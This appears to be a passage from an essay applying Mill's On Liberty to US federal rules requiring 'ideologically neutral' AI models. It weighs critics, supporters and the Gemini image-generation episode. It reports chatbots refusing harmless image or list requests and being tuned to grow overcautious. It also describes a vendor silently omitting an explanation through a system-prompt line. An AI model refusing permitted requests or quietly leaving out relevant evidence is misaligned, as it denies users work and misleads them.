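Joshi adds practical difficulties for censors who appeal to usefulness. A belief's effects on a whole society are hard to measure and can change, so a myth that helped in wartime may do damage in peace. Inaccurate beliefs are also useful only within limits. Optimism may improve a candidate's job interview, but no amount of it would enable an ordinary person to beat the boxer Floyd Mayweather. Even a censor who protects a helpful falsehood therefore has to let people show when it has strayed too far from reality. The evidence may be scattered among many people, none of whom has enough to make the case alone, and a censor who silences each of them for having too little will never learn all of it.

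### Opinions that are partly true

Mill thought it more common for two conflicting opinions to each be partly true than for one to be true and the other false. Popular opinions on moral and political subjects, he argued, are often true but seldom the whole truth, and a rejected opinion often contains some of the missing part, usually in an exaggerated form.

Mill's example was Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who attacked civilization when nearly all educated people admired it. Mill thought Rousseau's contemporaries were, on the whole, closer to the truth than Rousseau was. But Rousseau saw things they had missed, including the value of a simple life and the demoralizing effect of an artificial society. A censor who had suppressed the less accurate view would have lost these truths.

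Similarly, officials who looked only at the adjusted figures for the pay gap might reject the claim about discrimination as mostly wrong, and lose whatever it could explain about the choice of occupation. This part of Mill's case assumes less than the argument from fallibility, because officials can lose something by silencing an opinion even when they know it is mostly false.

Mill conceded that free discussion often hardens partisans, who reject a truth more violently when an opponent states it. He thought the benefit went to calmer bystanders, who hear both sides and can combine the parts of the truth that each side holds. He also thought that, on the great open political questions, whichever opinion was in the minority at a given time and place deserved encouragement as well as toleration, because it usually represented neglected interests.

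### Dead dogma

Finally, Mill thought that suppressing the other side does harm even when the accepted opinion is entirely true and everyone knows it, because a belief that nobody contests becomes a "dead dogma, not a living truth". Pomona College's notes describe an imaginary wand that makes racist beliefs or extreme vaccine denial disappear with no downside. On that reading, Mill would say that nobody should use it.

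Without debate, believers first forget the grounds for their belief. Outside mathematics, where all the argument is on one side, knowing that something is true involves knowing why the alternatives are wrong. An astronomer who cannot explain what is wrong with an Earth-centered system does not fully understand the reasons for the Sun-centered one. Mill estimated that on moral and political subjects, three-quarters of the case for any opinion consists of explaining away what seems to favor a different one. "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that," he wrote. Such a person may be right, but has no basis for preferring their opinion to its rival and may abandon it at the first plausible objection. Mill thought people need to hear objections from someone who believes them, because their own teachers state them weakly and attach the answers.

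Mill thought that after people forget the grounds for a belief, they begin to lose its meaning too. In his example, Christians of his own day sincerely agreed that the poor are blessed and that they should love their neighbors as themselves, but they followed the customs of their class and country when deciding how to behave. The early Christians, who had to defend their creed against a hostile world, had treated the same sayings as instructions. Mill also claimed that a dead creed can keep new convictions out of a person's mind while doing nothing for that mind itself.

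Mill considered the suggestion that ordinary people may trust experts to know the reasons for an opinion, so long as those experts can answer every objection to it. He replied that experts cannot answer objections that nobody is free to state, and that nobody can tell whether an answer is satisfactory unless objectors are free to say it is not.

Pomona College's version of the argument includes the premise that people consider the reasons against their beliefs only if other people present them. This is too strong as stated, and Mill came close to admitting it. He praised Cicero for studying his opponents' case even more closely than his own. He also accepted that the number of undisputed truths would grow as humanity improved, and he welcomed this. He thought the loss of living opponents was a real drawback of agreement, but that the benefit outweighed it. He wanted teachers to find a substitute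 for those opponents and named two from the past: Socrates' method of questioning people until they saw that they did not understand their own opinions, and the formal disputations of medieval universities.

This concession limits the argument, because suppression need not turn a belief into dead dogma if good teaching can supply the missing opposition. Mill still thought it absurd to go to such trouble while silencing people who would provide that opposition for nothing. Lifting a ban is also not enough to revive a belief. At Speakers' Corner in London's Hyde Park, anyone may stand on a box and talk, but Larvor sees no discussion there because nobody has to answer anybody else. Parliaments and law courts test ideas better, but they rely on rules of procedure and a powerful person to preside. Mill did not want the state to referee public debate because he expected the powerful to benefit.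 Larvor concludes that Mill's argument supports a right to fair discussion that no government could safely guarantee.

### The corn dealer and the angry crowd

Mill's argument has limits, some of which he set himself. Macleod argues that it covers only claims that can be true or false, which makes it much narrower than free speech in American law, which also protects acts such as flag burning. Turner notes that Mill recommended liberty for societies he considered "civilized" and accepted despotism for the rest, a restriction few of his admirers would now defend.

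He was less willing to make exceptions for tone. Some people in his day, as now, would permit any opinion if it was expressed temperately. Mill replied that people tend to find an opponent intemperate when the attack is hard to answer. He also argued that a rule against abusive language would favor the prevailing opinion, because its defenders can be rude and win praise for their zeal, while dissenters already have to speak carefully to be heard.

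Mill's best-known limit on expressing opinions comes at the start of the following chapter and concerns the circumstances in which someone speaks. He argues that nobody should interfere when a newspaper prints the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that someone may deserve punishment for voicing it to an excited crowd outside a corn dealer's house, or for handing it around the same crowd on a placard.

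The opinion and its truth or falsity are the same in both places. Outside the house, however, the words incite the crowd to attack the dealer, and it may do so before anyone can reply. Punishing the speaker does not stop anyone from arguing the next morning that corn dealers starve the poor, so people can still correct a mistake.

Jacobson argues convincingly that the example makes no exception for harmful opinions. The newspaper article could also hurt the dealer, perhaps badly, if enough readers believed it and took their business elsewhere, and Mill protects it anyway. On Jacobson's reading, the speech outside the house loses its protection because incitement, like fraud, is an act that happens to consist of words. Mill drew the line just as narrowly in a footnote on the killing of tyrants. He wrote that people should be free to argue that such killing is right, and that inciting someone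 to a particular killing may deserve punishment, but only if an overt act has followed and is at least probably connected to the words.

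## The case that neutrality mandates assume infallibility

A neutrality mandate is a government rule requiring AI models to be free of ideological or partisan bias. Mill wanted people to hear more than one side, and critics of the US rules think the rules will make that less likely. These critics include civil-liberties groups such as the Brennan Center for Justice, EFF and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), as well as scholars of procurement law. The free-market think tank R Street has also raised concerns about government overreach.

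These critics argue mostly from the First Amendment and federal contracting, but their case closely fits Mill's argument. Officials decide which claims count as ideology, and vendors who are unsure what counts avoid anything that might. Because most vendors sell the government the same model they sell everybody else, the public loses answers that officials had no power to forbid. If the critics are right, officials are settling questions for people who never hear the other side, which is what Mill meant by the assumption of infallibility.

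### Who decides what counts as ideology

An agency that refuses to buy ideological models needs someone to distinguish ideology from fact. In *The GSA’s Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, Tillipman (2026) accepts that agencies may demand accuracy and freedom from deliberate slant, but objects that the government that named its order "Preventing Woke AI" would also judge neutrality.

CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026) went further in their joint comments on GSA's first draft. They argued that nobody can define or measure ideological neutrality in technical terms, and that the draft contradicted itself by requiring unbiased models while listing particular viewpoints as disfavored.

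The charge of contradiction is too strong. A rule against all dogmas can name one without permitting the others, just as a rule against bribery can mention envelopes of cash without permitting other bribes. But naming one dogma leads officials to look for it first. If they look for no others, the rule will be one-sided in practice despite its neutral wording.

There is some evidence of biased enforcement. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) describes a warning from a coalition of civil-society groups that buying Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, violated the president's order. The coalition pointed to answers that promoted the idea of a "white genocide" in South Africa and cast doubt on the Holocaust's death toll. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, had told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions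 for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". As of March 2026, the administration was still expanding its use of Grok. But Hickok mainly objects that the rules are too weak, because vendors test their own models and existing contracts largely escape review. Lax enforcement against one vendor supports the charge of bias, but it also suggests that the rules may frighten vendors less than other critics suppose.

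A Missouri case shows how easily an official can mistake an opinion for a fact. According to Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025), the state's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had put Trump last when asked to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey complained that the chatbots appeared to disregard "objective historical facts". Any such ranking is a judgment, regardless of who comes last. Bailey was a state official and was not enforcing the federal order, so his letters are not evidence of how federal buyers behave.

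The government has a reasonable reply. OMB left DEI out of its version of the neutrality principle. Rozenshtein (2025), in *Evaluating the “Woke AI” Executive Order*, separates a "strong" neutrality that no model can achieve from a "weak" one that forbids firm, unsolicited stances on contested issues unless the model makes clear that it is taking one. Most people can tell an open-minded conversation partner from an activist without a perfect definition of neutrality, and a public buyer may sensibly prefer the open-minded partner.

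This works for a model that lectures users, but it helps less when the dispute is over whether a claim belongs in a factual answer at all. Rozenshtein notes that the order attacks DEI almost entirely in its opening statement of purpose, which is supposedly nonbinding, and that the definitions omit the term. An official who wants to know what the term means will probably consult that statement anyway, which describes DEI as including unconscious bias and systemic racism.

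### Why vendors might avoid more than the rules forbid

Axios (2025) reported that when the order appeared, CDT called neutrality an "impossible, vague standard" that the administration could use for its own purposes. Vagueness gives officials discretion and also changes what vendors do before any official acts.

Suppose a vendor holds a federal contract worth $20 million and thinks there is a 1% chance that giving a certain kind of answer will make it lose the contract. The expected loss is 0.01 × $20 million = $200,000. If giving that answer is worth $50,000 to the vendor in satisfied users, the vendor will stop giving it, even though it is 99% sure the answer would not endanger the contract.

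Suppose instead that the vendor trusts the agency to send a notice first and allow a correction, which would cost $100,000. The expected loss falls to $1,000, and the vendor keeps the answer. The figures are invented, but they show how much the vendor's decision depends on the "reasonable period to cure" that the order provides. Over-avoidance is likely only if vendors face some other large penalty or doubt they will get that period.

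They have grounds for doubt. Tillipman warned that GSA's first draft exposed contractors to the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages and rewards whistleblowers, while holding them responsible for other companies' models. The government could also keep its tests secret. The Brennan Center's *How Trump’s AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) asks what would happen if a chatbot's answer offended the administration and went viral. Trump had recently threatened to cancel SpaceX's contracts after falling out with Musk, though he backed down.

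In early 2026 Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude after Anthropic resisted its use for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The dispute was about permitted uses rather than slanted answers, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth presented it as a fight against "woke AI". The Nextgov commentary *The Pentagon’s ‘woke AI’ problem* (2026) observed that the government was removing a model that had made significant progress toward the neutrality it wanted. Another vendor could reasonably conclude that a good record on neutrality offers limited protection against being dropped.

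However, Tillipman notes that leading AI companies earn only a small share of their revenue from federal contracts. Hickok reports that xAI agreed to supply Grok for 42 cents per agency and that OpenAI agreed to supply its product for a dollar. Such companies could give up these contracts, and Will found that some warned in their comments on GSA's June draft that they might sell to the government through other channels. The Pentagon has more leverage. In July 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and the Brennan Center expects these to lead to larger contracts.

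The truth-seeking principle should also discourage evasion, because an answer that leaves out relevant evidence is poor factual analysis. In practice, evasion is harder to detect than an unwelcome statement. A tester can search a thousand answers for an unwelcome phrase in seconds, but has to know the subject to notice that an explanation is missing.

### A health agency's question about maternal deaths

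Suppose an analyst at a federal health agency asks a model why Black women in the United States die of pregnancy-related causes at about three times the rate of white women. A good answer would give the figures and the explanations researchers have proposed. These include chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, gaps in insurance, the quality of the hospitals where women give birth, and the way staff respond when patients report symptoms. It would mention unconscious bias among staff and add that researchers disagree about how much it contributes.

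Read literally, the order allows this answer, because reporting a hypothesis along with the evidence does not manipulate a response in favor of a dogma. The truth-seeking principle arguably requires it. But the order's opening section counts incorporating the concept of unconscious bias as a form of DEI, and the vendor cannot know which passage an official will rely on.

A very cautious vendor might install a filter that blocks questions about race and health. The Brennan Center points out that such filters are crude. OpenAI once filtered certain people's names, and ChatGPT refused to answer questions about the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain unless the user added his middle initial. A filter on "racial disparities" would similarly miss "differences in outcomes by race" while blocking routine work that the agency needs.

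More likely, the vendor would add a line to the system prompt telling the model not to attribute differences between racial groups to bias or racism unless the user raises the subject. The analyst would then get an answer about blood pressure, insurance and hospitals. Every sentence would be true, and nothing would indicate that an explanation was missing. The agency might pay for blood-pressure clinics and never examine how maternity wards handle complaints of pain.

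The harm from this omission depends on how important the missing explanation is, which the analyst could not learn from the model's answer. An analyst who already suspected bias could ask about it and get a full reply, because the rules exempt what a user requests, so the omission would mislead only people who did not know to ask. In Route Fifty's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025), a former official made a similar point about training data, predicting that removing material on disfavored topics in the name of truth "will almost certainly introduce biases".

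Instead of leaving things out, the vendor could more safely keep the full answer and publish a specification stating that the model reports the leading explanations for group differences, including discrimination, with the evidence for each. The order lets vendors meet its transparency requirement for ideological judgments with such disclosures. Rozenshtein considers that a low bar, since Anthropic and xAI already publish their system prompts. Disclosure is the government's best answer to the charge of over-avoidance, but it works less well under the Department of Energy (2026) clause, which has no explicit exception for disclosed judgments.

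### From federal models to everyone else's

The critics think the damage would spread beyond the government, because the vendor would not change only the health agency's copy of the model. In the Brennan Center's example, a college student who asks ChatGPT about climate change is likely to get much the same answer as an Environmental Protection Agency employee reviewing grant applications. EFF argues that lucrative government contracts can push companies to add features or biases they would not otherwise choose, and that these often reach ordinary users. It says 60% of Americans get information from language models.

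This is plausible because federal procurement rules generally direct agencies toward commercial products on commercial terms, and Tillipman notes that many agencies use the same models as private customers.

The government answers that the order covers only the government's own purchases. The order also states that Washington should hesitate to regulate the private market. On a Lawfare podcast, Rozenshtein agreed with Kevin Frazier that a company could sell a "woke" model to one group of customers and a "traditional family values" model to another, and that the order would apply only to the version offered to the government. In his article, he argues that separate versions are feasible because the ban on intentionally encoding judgments targets the later stages of training. A developer can fine-tune one base model differently for different customers, though he concedes this is not trivial.

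Whether avoidance spreads therefore depends on how a vendor steers its model. An extra line in a system prompt is easy to confine to one customer, so members of the public who asked about maternal deaths could still get the full answer. Changes to training text or raters' instructions are more likely to reach everyone, because a second version of the model needs its own training and testing, which small companies are the least able to afford.

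Even if a federal contract covered only a separate version of a model, the vendor would have a reason to change the public version if a screenshot of a consumer's conversation could endanger the contract. The FTC's July 2026 proposal also makes it harder to say that the government is leaving the private market alone. Only measurements of models' answers can show whether the models have shifted since the order.

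### Is refusing to buy a form of silencing?

EFF concedes that the First Amendment allows the government to choose to buy only services that reflect its own views, but objects to the government using that power to influence what the public can get. US courts make a similar distinction.

In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government fund family-planning services while refusing to pay for them to discuss abortion. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), it struck down a rule that groups receiving money to fight HIV/AIDS must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its money paid for but not what the recipients professed as organizations. In a case about a trash hauler who had criticized the county, the Court also held that officials may not punish contractors for protected speech.

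Rozenshtein places the order on the *Rust* side of this line and considers it probably constitutional because its two principles work as product specifications. A developer's best counterargument would be that it can't realistically maintain two models, so the specification for one controls the other. The Brennan Center sees a stronger First Amendment claim if officials dislike a model's answer and threaten the vendor's contracts to force changes.

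Mill's test, unlike the courts', is whether people can still hear the other side, and a refusal to buy does not by itself prevent that. If the health agency turns down a model that mentions unconscious bias, researchers can still publish on the subject, other customers can still buy the model, and anyone can argue that the agency was wrong. Brookings compares the order with China's requirement that AI outputs align with Communist Party ideology. But China's rules cover what the public may use, so the comparison is misleading unless federal preferences spread to public models.

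Mill thought that opinion could be silenced without a law. In *On Liberty* he wrote that depriving people of "the means of earning their bread" could suppress opinion as effectively as prison. He made an exception for people rich enough not to depend on anyone's goodwill. The largest AI companies are similarly independent, at least where civilian contracts are concerned. But the threat of losing sales could silence, in Mill's sense, a small firm that sells mainly to federal agencies.

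Mill's argument applies more directly to the government's secret tests. He allowed people to act on their judgment as long as others were free to show that it was wrong. A vendor that doesn't know which answers failed, or why, cannot show that the tester was wrong. The June draft partly addressed this by requiring GSA to reveal its benchmarks when it relied on them to penalize a contractor.

### What the October clause changed

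In August 2026, CDT, EFF, EPIC and the civil-rights group Upturn objected to that draft too. According to EPIC (2026), they complained that it still left the principles undefined, let the government choose its own benchmarks, and could make a contractor that failed them pay decommissioning costs. They feared that developers would alter their models to suit whichever administration was in office.

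The final clause addresses much of this. It does not ban ideological judgments, so contractors no longer have to guess which ones are banned. The duty to use "reasonable efforts" is close to what BSA, a software industry group, had requested. The 25% cap on decommissioning costs limits one of the penalties that make over-avoidance rational. In the health example, the vendor could defend the full answer as more accurate, which is the standard the clause sets.

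The critics mostly agreed. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT said that the scaled-back version would have "significantly fewer harmful effects" and offered less opportunity for political misuse. Tillipman said the changes reflected how technically and contractually unworkable the requirement had been.

Their remaining worries are about who applies the standard. Anex-Ries warned that an administration with a political agenda could interpret even "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" broadly, and that the clause left officials some room to coerce a vendor. Corynne McSherry of EFF supported testing models for bias but feared that officials could use "unsolicited ideological content" to reject a vendor over anything they chose to call ideological. In the health example, a tester could object to the sentence on unconscious bias because the analyst had not asked about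 it. The government can also still suspend a model at any time.

GSA's clause remains in force until the agency rescinds it or replaces it through formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment. The president's order and OMB's memorandum also remain in force. In *The Most Important Phrase in GSA’s Revised AI Clause Has No Definition* (2026), written about the June draft, Tillipman expected other agencies to use the clause as a template. She also argued that contracts are a poor substitute for legislation because they lack its accountability, deliberation and permanence.

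## The case that neutrality rules remove a dogma

Supporters of the order think that AI companies had already decided which conclusions their models should favor, and that the government is only declining to pay for the result. If they are right, the developers were assuming infallibility, rather than the government, as critics claim. A neutrality mandate would then remove a dogma that hardly anyone outside those companies could contest.

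### Values that users never saw

Christopher Rufo, a conservative activist, helped define "woke AI" for the order at the request of David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI. Writing in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, Rufo argued that every AI company builds values into its models, whether or not it admits it, and that the only question is which values. The investor Marc Andreessen, another Trump adviser, said on a podcast that the bias was "100% intentional", according to WCCB Charlotte's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government*. He described large groups of employees who write such policies down and encode them.

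Supporters also complain that users cannot see these choices. City Journal readers know roughly what its politics are and can allow for them, but someone who asks a chatbot about the pay gap gets an answer in the tone of a reference book. Rufo's main example of built-in values is Anthropic's constitution, which fits this complaint badly because the company publishes it.

Supporters also point to the number of people affected. The order's statement of purpose predicts that AI will play a critical role in how Americans learn and get information. A White House fact sheet released the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), adds that ideological bias erodes public trust in AI. Rufo described a future in which nearly all information passes through AI systems and a few developers shape what billions of people perceive.

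Supporters conclude from these premises that a rule against hidden judgments reopens questions that developers had closed. The order exempts judgments that users request or can readily see, so supporters say the government is not forbidding any conclusion and users can again weigh the answer for themselves.

The argument depends on whether developers steered their models without telling users. The White House offered three examples without naming any model. Its wording ("another AI model") suggests several products, but news reports show that Google's Gemini gave answers matching all three in February 2024.

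### Google's image generator

Early that month, Google gave Gemini the ability to create pictures of people. Users who asked for the Founding Fathers, Vikings or medieval knights got nonwhite ones. According to the Washington Examiner's *Google apologizes for ‘offensive’ AI Gemini image generator*, this happened even when a user asked for a white person. About three weeks after the launch, Google turned the feature off.

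*If It Ain't Woke, Don't Fix It* (chavenet, 2024) quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's explanation of the likely mechanism. Image models tend to overproduce the most common version of whatever a user requests. To compensate, developers often use software that randomly adds descriptions to the request before the image model receives it. Mowshowitz thought Gemini did this far too much and in absurd places.

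Suppose the software adds one of four racial descriptions, chosen at random, to each picture. A user who wants four football players will almost certainly get a mixed group, which is reasonable. A user who wants four tenth-century Vikings has only a (1/4)^4 chance, or about 0.4%, of getting four white ones. Google's real system was surely more complicated, but the example shows how a rule that is sensible for football players can give wrong results for Vikings even if nobody intended it.

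Google's own account is similar. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company has users all over the world, and that people who ask for a picture of someone walking a dog may want to see a range of people. Raghavan identified two mistakes: the tuning did not allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong, and over time the model became much more cautious than Google intended, refusing harmless requests. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted the model to create inaccurate historical images or refuse to depict any particular group. Hetzner (2024), in *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias*, reported that Google's chief executive told employees the results were unacceptable.

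The White House attributed the pictures to a model "trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy". The pictures were inaccurate, and the explanation is partly right, since Google admits that it deliberately tuned for diversity. Andreessen went further and described an override requiring everybody to be Black, which nothing in Google's account supports. Google had an obvious motive to call the episode an accident, but it seems unlikely to have invited that much ridicule on purpose.

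Supporters of the order don't need the stronger claim. If Mowshowitz was right, users typed one request and Google's software sent the image model a different one without telling them. This is the best evidence in the order for undisclosed steering. But the order might not have covered it, because its rules apply to language models and Gemini's pictures came from a separate image model, Imagen 2. OMB asks agencies to apply its guidance to image tools only "where practicable".

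### Refusals, and a question about nuclear war

The order's second example is a model that would not produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for other races. Fox Business' *Racial bias in artificial intelligence* describes how Fox News Digital put that request to four chatbots. Gemini replied that it was "hesitant" because the media had long favored white people, and it offered pictures of other groups. Microsoft's Copilot asked for a more descriptive prompt and never produced a picture. ChatGPT drew planets, books and a large DNA helix, but no people. Meta AI complied for every race. In a separate test, however, it refused to list significant white Americans but listed members of other groups.

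So the example is accurate, and the problem was not confined to one company. Each of the four chatbots treated white people differently on at least one of the reporters' five prompts. But Copilot did so on only one, and answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the test cannot show how common such refusals were. It also cannot show why they happened. The companies may have shared a political outlook, or they may all have overcorrected for fear of producing racist material.

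In the third example, a user asked Gemini whether it would be acceptable to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a prominent transgender woman, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. To misgender someone is to refer to them as the wrong gender. Gemini said no. The White House mentioned only that answer, but according to Pinkvilla's *Elon Musk Attacks Google Over Gemini AI's Response On Misgendering Caitlyn Jenner*, Gemini then called the question complex, with no easy answer, and began listing considerations.

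Musk called the answer extremely alarming. But the Daily Dot (2024) reported that his model, Grok, gave the fact-checker Robert Graham nearly the same answer and added that it is "never acceptable to intentionally misgender someone." Other users got more nuanced replies that reached the same conclusion. Musk had promoted Grok as an anti-woke chatbot, so his company is unlikely to have trained this answer into it on purpose. Grok more probably picked it up from its training text, which may have included other chatbots' answers. The order bans only judgments that developers encode intentionally, so it may not forbid its most memorable example.

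### Mill on prevailing opinion

Critics of the order cite Mill against government officials, and its supporters can cite him too. In *John Stuart Mill’s enduring arguments for free speech*, written for the free-speech group FIRE, Eduardo (2024) argues that Mill worried most about social pressure to conform, rather than government action. In the introduction to *On Liberty*, Mill asked for protection against "the tyranny of the prevailing opinion and feeling", which he thought could be harder to escape than many kinds of political oppression because it reaches further into the details of people's lives.

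Although an AI company cannot fine or imprison anyone, it can train a model to reflect what its staff consider respectable opinion, and the model will repeat that opinion in millions of private conversations. Mill thought that open conflict between two halves of the truth did less harm than the "quiet suppression of half of it". A chatbot that leaves out half of an answer without saying so fits that description.

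Supporters can also point to the order's requirement that models acknowledge uncertainty. A model that explains why economists disagree about the adjusted pay gap helps readers judge its answer. Rozenshtein considers this requirement the most valuable part of the truth-seeking principle because it encourages models to indicate when they lack an answer instead of confidently making one up. He is less impressed by the word "objectivity" and thinks verifiable claims and openness about sources would be easier to apply.

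But Mill also distrusted governments that acted for the majority. He wrote that a government's silencing of opinion does as much harm, or more, when the public supports it as when the public opposes it. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* reported that, on the day he signed the order, Trump said the American people did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. For Mill, such popular support would not have justified suppressing anything, so the order's supporters have to argue instead that refusing to buy a model suppresses nothing.

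### Would the rule catch a conservative dogma?

One way to test a neutrality rule is to swap the ideologies and check whether the result stays the same. Suppose two developers secretly train their models, one to explain crime rates only by systemic racism and the other only by the breakdown of the family. The order's neutrality principle forbids both, since each developer has encoded a judgment that users cannot see. The statement of purpose, however, lists systemic racism as part of DEI and names no conservative idea. Officials who work from that list instead of the principle will notice only the first developer.

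Sacks told reporters that "really DEI is the main one". Supporters can reasonably reply that naming one dogma does not permit the others, and that OMB's version of the principle names none. The fact sheet weakens their case because it presents the order as part of a campaign to end DEI and quotes Trump's promise to terminate every DEI program in the federal government. Rufo wants models "aligned with America's national interests", but a model trained to favor those interests in a dispute over trade or war would take a side.

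At a Senate hearing in September 2025, Senator Ed Markey raised the reverse case by showing Michael Kratsios of the White House a post in which Grok described itself as trained to be a conservative alternative. Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025), a letter to OMB from a coalition of advocacy groups, quotes Kratsios as replying that a model would violate the order if it "wasn't truth seeking or accurate". His answer implies that conservative models get no exemption, but because it addressed accuracy rather than ideology, it leaves open whether a hidden conservative slant would itself be a violation. When Senator Jacky Rosen brought up Grok's antisemitic answers, Kratsios agreed that they were obviously not truth-seeking.

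Fifteen days after the hearing, GSA announced an agreement that made Grok available to every federal agency until March 2027. The coalition treated Kratsios's testimony as an official admission that Grok's outputs violated the order. That is fair for the answers the senators read out, but Kratsios did not rule on the model GSA later bought. Supporters can add that the order's contract terms apply to contracts signed after OMB's guidance, issued that December. Vendors on the other side politically got lenient treatment too. Google, the source of the order's examples, won a Pentagon agreement in the month Trump signed the order, and so did Anthropic, whose model Rufo says many people consider the most left-wing.

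The charge of one-sided enforcement is therefore unproven, but the government has done little to rebut it. The coalition asked OMB to publish any safety tests or risk assessments of Grok, and Public Citizen (2026) was still objecting to federal use of the model the following February. Officials could settle much of the argument by running the same paired prompts on every vendor's model and publishing all the results.

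### Disclosure without a judge of neutrality

If the problem is that nobody can see developers' values, the government could require disclosure instead of neutrality. The order already goes much of the way toward this by letting vendors disclose their ideological judgments. Under a pure disclosure rule, officials would not have to decide what counts as ideology. A company could sell the government a progressive or a conservative model, as long as it labeled the model honestly.

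If Google had published its rules for rewriting picture requests, Gemini's users would have known why their Vikings looked wrong, and critics might have spotted the flaw sooner. Disclosure would have helped less with the answer about Jenner. If nobody at Google or at Musk's company wrote a rule about misgendering, there was no rule to publish, and only testing would have revealed the pattern. A useful disclosure rule therefore has to cover test results as well as instructions, as OMB's longer list does.

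Supporters of neutrality have two good replies. First, few people read specifications, so a dogma disclosed in one works much like a hidden dogma. Second, a health agency that buys a model needs correct answers, and a notice that some answers are wrong does not correct them. The second reply is decisive for factual claims, and the order's truth-seeking principle rightly has no exception for disclosed errors. It is much weaker where people disagree about values, because the agency has no agreed answer to insist on.

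The present rules also send much of the information to the wrong people. Under OMB's memorandum, vendors give their documents to the agency, which does not have to pass them on to the employee or citizen who reads the model's answers. Resellers may not have much information to give. Harper reported that the Pentagon's October guidance repeats OMB's warning that more information is available closer to the original developer.

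Two less conspicuous items on OMB's longer list might help readers more. Agencies may ask about features that make a model cite its sources and about tools for comparing several models' outputs. An analyst who sees two models give different explanations of the pay gap learns that the question is open, and no official has to decide which model is right.

### Who should correct the developers

Senator Markey wrote to Google that the order was "factually baseless" (Senator Markey's office, 2025). Google's own account of its image generator makes that hard to maintain. Developers do steer their models, and in that case the results were plainly false. But many supporters of the order claim more than this, and tuning pictures for racial variety is quite different from tuning answers to favor a political party. Michigan Public (2025) reported that AI scholars saw no proof that anyone had intentionally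 designed a major chatbot to give liberal answers and censor conservative ones. Some studies have found left-of-center answers, but these can depend on the wording of the question or on the web pages a model draws on.

Someone can accept that developers steer their models and still not want the government to correct them. Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, told reporters that ideological neutrality in AI models is "really just unworkable". The American Bazaar quoted him as expecting the leading labs to end up changing their speech to suit the politics of the moment. The Gemini case gives this view some support, because users exposed the problem within weeks and Google withdrew the feature seventeen months before Trump signed the order, without any official having to define ideology.

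Supporters can answer that public ridicule corrects only the most absurd mistakes. Anyone can see what is wrong with a nonwhite Viking, while a slanted paragraph about wages may go unnoticed for years. This is a fair point, but officials will find the slanted paragraph just as hard to detect, and they have political interests of their own.

A better reply is that the government has to buy some model, and every model comes with somebody's values, so it may as well ask for accuracy and even-handedness. This is persuasive for the government's own purchases, but Rufo defends the order on broader grounds. He writes that the order rests on the theory that federal contracts give Washington enormous influence over technology companies, and that its requirements will shape the future of AI. Critics fear this effect on models that the public uses, while Rufo counts it as a benefit. Anyone who shares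 his aim needs to explain why officials are better placed than developers to decide what those models treat as settled.

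## The case that Mill's argument does not reach AI training

Critics of the order accuse the government of assuming infallibility, and its supporters accuse the developers of the same thing. Both sides take for granted that Mill's argument applies to language models. Mill was writing about people who stop other people from expressing their opinions. A developer who adjusts a model's weights may be doing something so different that neither accusation makes sense.

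### A model has no opinion to silence

If a developer trains its model never to say that discrimination explains most of the pay gap, it is hard to name anyone the developer has silenced. Economists who attribute most of the gap to discrimination can still publish, teach and go on television. The model has lost nothing if it had no belief to express.

Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, develops this thought as a point of American law. Companies design chatbots to produce almost any idea, including many that nobody at the company has considered and some that everybody there would reject, so he argues that the answers are not the company's speech. He compares the developer to a parent, who is not speaking when the child speaks. The answers are not the user's speech either, because people consult a chatbot to get something other than their own thoughts. The only remaining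 candidate is the model, which has no constitutional rights.

An AI system may have no moral rights either. In *Free to Speak, Not to Listen* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Étienne Brown cites the view that only conscious beings can fare well or badly, and that only beings that can fare well or badly have moral rights. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could be conscious, but answering the objection doesn't require settling that question.

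Mill thought that silencing an opinion harms the people who would have heard it, especially those who disagree with it. His argument therefore requires an audience but not a conscious speaker. At a panel that the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) hosted in September, the lawyer Corbin Barthold observed that Aristotle, who died in Greece more than 2,000 years ago, may have no First Amendment rights, but that Americans have a right to read him. The same reasoning applies to an argument with no author. If a program accidentally printed a sound new argument about the pay gap, readers could test it as well as they could an economist's, and destroying the printout would harm them just as much.

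Legal scholars have reached a similar result from free-speech doctrine. Massaro and Norton (2016), in *Siri-ously?*, found surprisingly few barriers to protecting a machine's speech, because the doctrine may no longer need the speaker to be human. Massaro, Norton and Kaminski, in *Siri-ously 2.0*, add that courts increasingly focus on the value of speech to listeners and on restraining the government, and less on speakers as such. Norton, in *Robotic Speakers and Human Listeners*, explains that speech helps listeners govern themselves, exposes them to knowledge and informs their choices. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, tells readers more bluntly that "attacks on AI speech are attacks on *you*."

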